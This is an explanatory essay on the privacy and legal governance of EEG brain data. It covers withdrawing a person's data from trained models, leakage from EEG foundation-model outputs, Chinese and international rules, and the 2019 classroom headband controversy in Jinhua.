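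*Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) examined the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. The review covered only policies, so it does not show how many companies actually sold data.

Public research datasets create a different problem, because nobody can be sure of deleting every copy once strangers have downloaded them. The rules of a 2026 brain-data contest at the World Robot Conference required informed consent and anonymisation, and based part of each team's score on how much valid EEG it collected. The organisers planned to turn the recordings into an open resource.

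### Withdrawing from a trained model

If Anna withdraws before training starts, NeuroDance can delete her file. Afterwards, her recording has influenced the model's weights. Each training step changes them according to

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηg(θₖ, Dₖ)

where θₖ is the list of weights after k steps, Dₖ is the batch of recordings used next, g is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η is the step size. If Anna's EEG was in the tenth batch, it changed the weights at that step. Every later g then depended on those changed weights. Subtracting the tenth step would leave her influence on all the others.

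The surest remedy is to train the model again without her. Developers can reduce the cost by dividing the participants into groups, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. With a thousand people in 20 groups, one withdrawal means retraining one model on the other 49 people. But if 30 people withdrew at random, they would affect about

20 × (1 − (19 ÷ 20)³⁰) ≈ 16

of the 20 models. Smaller groups also give each model less variety to learn from. Faster methods try to cancel one person's influence without retraining, but it is difficult to prove that they have removed all of it.

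Deleting the raw EEG but keeping a model's outputs does not fully protect privacy. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) examined the numerical descriptions of EEG that LaBraM and two other foundation models produce. Other software could partly recover the strengths of people's brain rhythms from these descriptions, and could link a description to a person if it had reference recordings of that person. Tai did not reconstruct the original waveforms and found no way to identify people who were absent from the reference set.

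Anna would also struggle to check whether a company had kept its word. Tai tested whether an outsider could tell which recordings had trained a classifier built on these models, and the scores ranged from 0.50 (chance) to 0.70 (1 is perfect). This difficulty protects participants from anyone trying to find out whether they took part, but it also makes it hard for them to prove that a company is still using a model trained on their data.

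### The Chinese rules

The main binding law is the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. It defines sensitive personal information as information whose leak or misuse could easily harm people's dignity, safety or property. It lists biometric and health information as examples but does not name brain data. 陈庭朗 (2026), in *脑机接口数据使用与保护研究*, argues that information from BCIs counts as sensitive. That seems the better reading for most of the July recordings, because they can help to identify people and may contain signs of illness.

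A company that relies on consent to process sensitive information must have a specific purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and how it could affect the person, and obtain separate consent for it. If the purpose changes, the company must obtain consent again. Before giving the data to another company that will decide how to use them, it must name the recipient and obtain separate consent for the transfer. A general agreement to "research and product development" would therefore be a weak basis for selling the EEG recorded in July.

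People can withdraw consent, and the company must then delete their information. If deletion is technically difficult, the company must stop all processing except storage and security measures. Withdrawal does not invalidate earlier processing, so a company could argue that training had finished before Anna withdrew and that the weights are not her personal information. She could reply that the model still contains information about her. The law does not mention trained models, so the answer probably depends on whether anyone can extract her information from the model.

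The law does not cover anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person from it or reverse the process. Removing names while keeping a list that links them to file numbers is only de-identification, so the law still applies. EEG with no such list is harder to classify, because it may single someone out without revealing their name.

The national science and technology ethics committee issued more specific guidance in 2023, the *脑机接口研究伦理指引* (guidelines on BCI research ethics). Under these, researchers should obtain written consent, let participants leave unconditionally at any stage, and have an ethics committee approve the consent process. That ethics committee must also approve what data researchers collect and who may see them. If new risks emerge, researchers should ask for consent again. The guidelines describe neural data as reflecting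 mental states, health, personality and information about property, which is more than current EEG can reliably show.

The science ministry issued these guidelines in February 2024 as a reference for institutions and researchers. They are not binding in themselves, but they repeat duties from laws that are. The guidelines concern research, but they would still be worth applying if NeuroDance described the July recording as a product demonstration, because its announced purpose was to collect data from people for AI development. Under another provision, researchers should avoid exaggerating their results and promptly correct misleading statements, which is relevant to the claims about AI understanding people's cognitive states.

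In the July 2025 industrial policy *Promoting the Innovative Development of the Brain-Computer Interface Industry*, seven national bodies instructed lower authorities and relevant enterprises. According to the commentary, national policy calls for a framework for governing how data is collected, stored and used, and for preventing leaks of brain privacy. Such a policy can lead to binding rules, but it does not give Anna a right she could enforce against a company.

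The founding plan for the industry ministry's BCI standards committee lists ethics and security as one of five areas of work, but schedules them for preliminary research. In September 2026 the medical regulator issued a standard for EEG datasets used by AI in BCI medical devices, numbered YY/T 2029–2026 according to TechNode's *China issues first AI-plus-brain-computer interface medical-device standard* (2026). Xinhua's *China issues world's first medical-device standard for AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) reports that it covers collection, annotation, storage and access, and takes effect on 1 September 2027. The "T" in the number means that the standard is recommended, not compulsory. The standard would apply to the July data only if someone used them to develop a medical device.

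### Rules elsewhere

In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Under it, governments should protect mental privacy and require informed consent, and neurotechnology should not be used on children for non-medical purposes. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neuroscience and neurotechnologies* (2026) are also non-binding, but they interpret Convention 108, a treaty that binds the countries that have joined it.

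At least four American states have passed laws that mention neural data: Colorado and California in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. Colorado's law requires consent but covers neural data only when a company uses or intends to use them to identify people, so it might not apply to a firm that measured attention without trying to identify anyone. California's law has no such condition, but it mainly lets people limit how companies use the data instead of requiring consent first.

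| Rule | What it would mean for a recording like July's | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| China's Personal Information Protection Law | separate consent, a specific purpose, deletion after withdrawal | yes |
| China's BCI ethics guidelines | written consent, ethics approval, unconditional withdrawal | no |
| China's 2025 industrial policy | plans for data governance | not a source of individual rights |
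| YY/T 2029–2026 | quality and access requirements if used for medical AI | recommended, from September 2027 |
| UNESCO recommendation | informed consent and mental privacy | no |
| US state laws | consent or limits on use, depending on the state | yes, for companies they cover |

On paper, China's general law gives participants stronger control than some American laws written specifically about neural data. Its effect depends on enforcement and on whether regulators accept a company's claim that its EEG data is anonymous.

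### The headbands in the classroom

China has already had a public argument about collecting EEG from groups. In October 2019, pictures spread online of pupils at a primary school in Jinhua, Zhejiang province, wearing BrainCo headbands. A light on the forehead turned red when the device rated a child as focused and blue when it rated them as distracted. Teachers and parents could see the scores. The stated purpose was to improve concentration.

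Many people online saw the headbands as surveillance and worried about the pressure on children who knew that adults were watching their scores. These were the main complaints, though the device's accuracy was also doubtful. At the end of the month, the local education authority told the school to stop using them and began an investigation.

The Jinhua school was part of a larger plan. In 2017 BrainCo said it hoped to collect data from 1.2 million people with its first 20,000 headbands and use it to improve AI for detecting attention and emotion. NeuroDance has a similar plan for recordings like the one in July, although nothing suggests that children took part in that one.

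BrainCo survived the affair, and its company profile (2026) reports $500 million in funding. But the rules are now stricter than they were in 2019. The Personal Information Protection Law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent. The ethics guidelines also call for strict control of BCI research in education and employment. Even so, the parent decides for the child, and a parent who signs a form because the whole class is taking part is not choosing very freely.

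### Whether brain data need their own law

Wang Yuxin (2026), in *The legal theoretical foundation and regulatory framework for neurodata protection*, describes a debate over whether to use existing law, amend it or create new rights. Wang favours an international declaration followed by a treaty. 陈庭朗 proposes a more modest change, dynamic consent, in which companies ask people for consent again as the use of their data changes.

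People who want special protection argue that brain signals are largely involuntary. A person can decide what to write in a message, but can't inspect their EEG before sending it or leave out the part that might indicate an illness. Existing laws also have gaps between them. IEEE Brain's *IEEE Advances Responsible Neurotechnology Standard* (2026) notes that consumer headbands are not regulated as medical devices, so health rules may not apply to them. Hannas and colleagues found that Chinese research on non-medical BCIs puts particular emphasis on detecting cognitive and emotional states, information that employers and governments would have reasons to want.

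Others argue that EEG is less exceptional than it sounds. Pernet and colleagues think that sharing most brain data is in theory no riskier than the behavioural profiling that digital companies do every day with clicks and typing rhythms. A camera can also detect drowsiness, but a law about neural data would not cover it. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural sources, so two companies could reach the same conclusion about a person and face different rules. Strict controls can also reduce the savings from sharing data. Pernet and colleagues cite an analysis of one data-sharing project that led to 913 publications. Collecting new data for those publications would have cost an estimated $0.89 billion to $1.71 billion.

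Whether brain data needs its own rules depends largely on whether EEG will reveal things that cameras, phones and medical records can't. At present it rarely does, which favours rules about what companies infer and how they use it, whichever sensor they use. Lawmakers could still decide, without creating a new human right, whether EEG counts as anonymous once names are removed and what a company must do with a model trained on a participant's data when that person withdraws.
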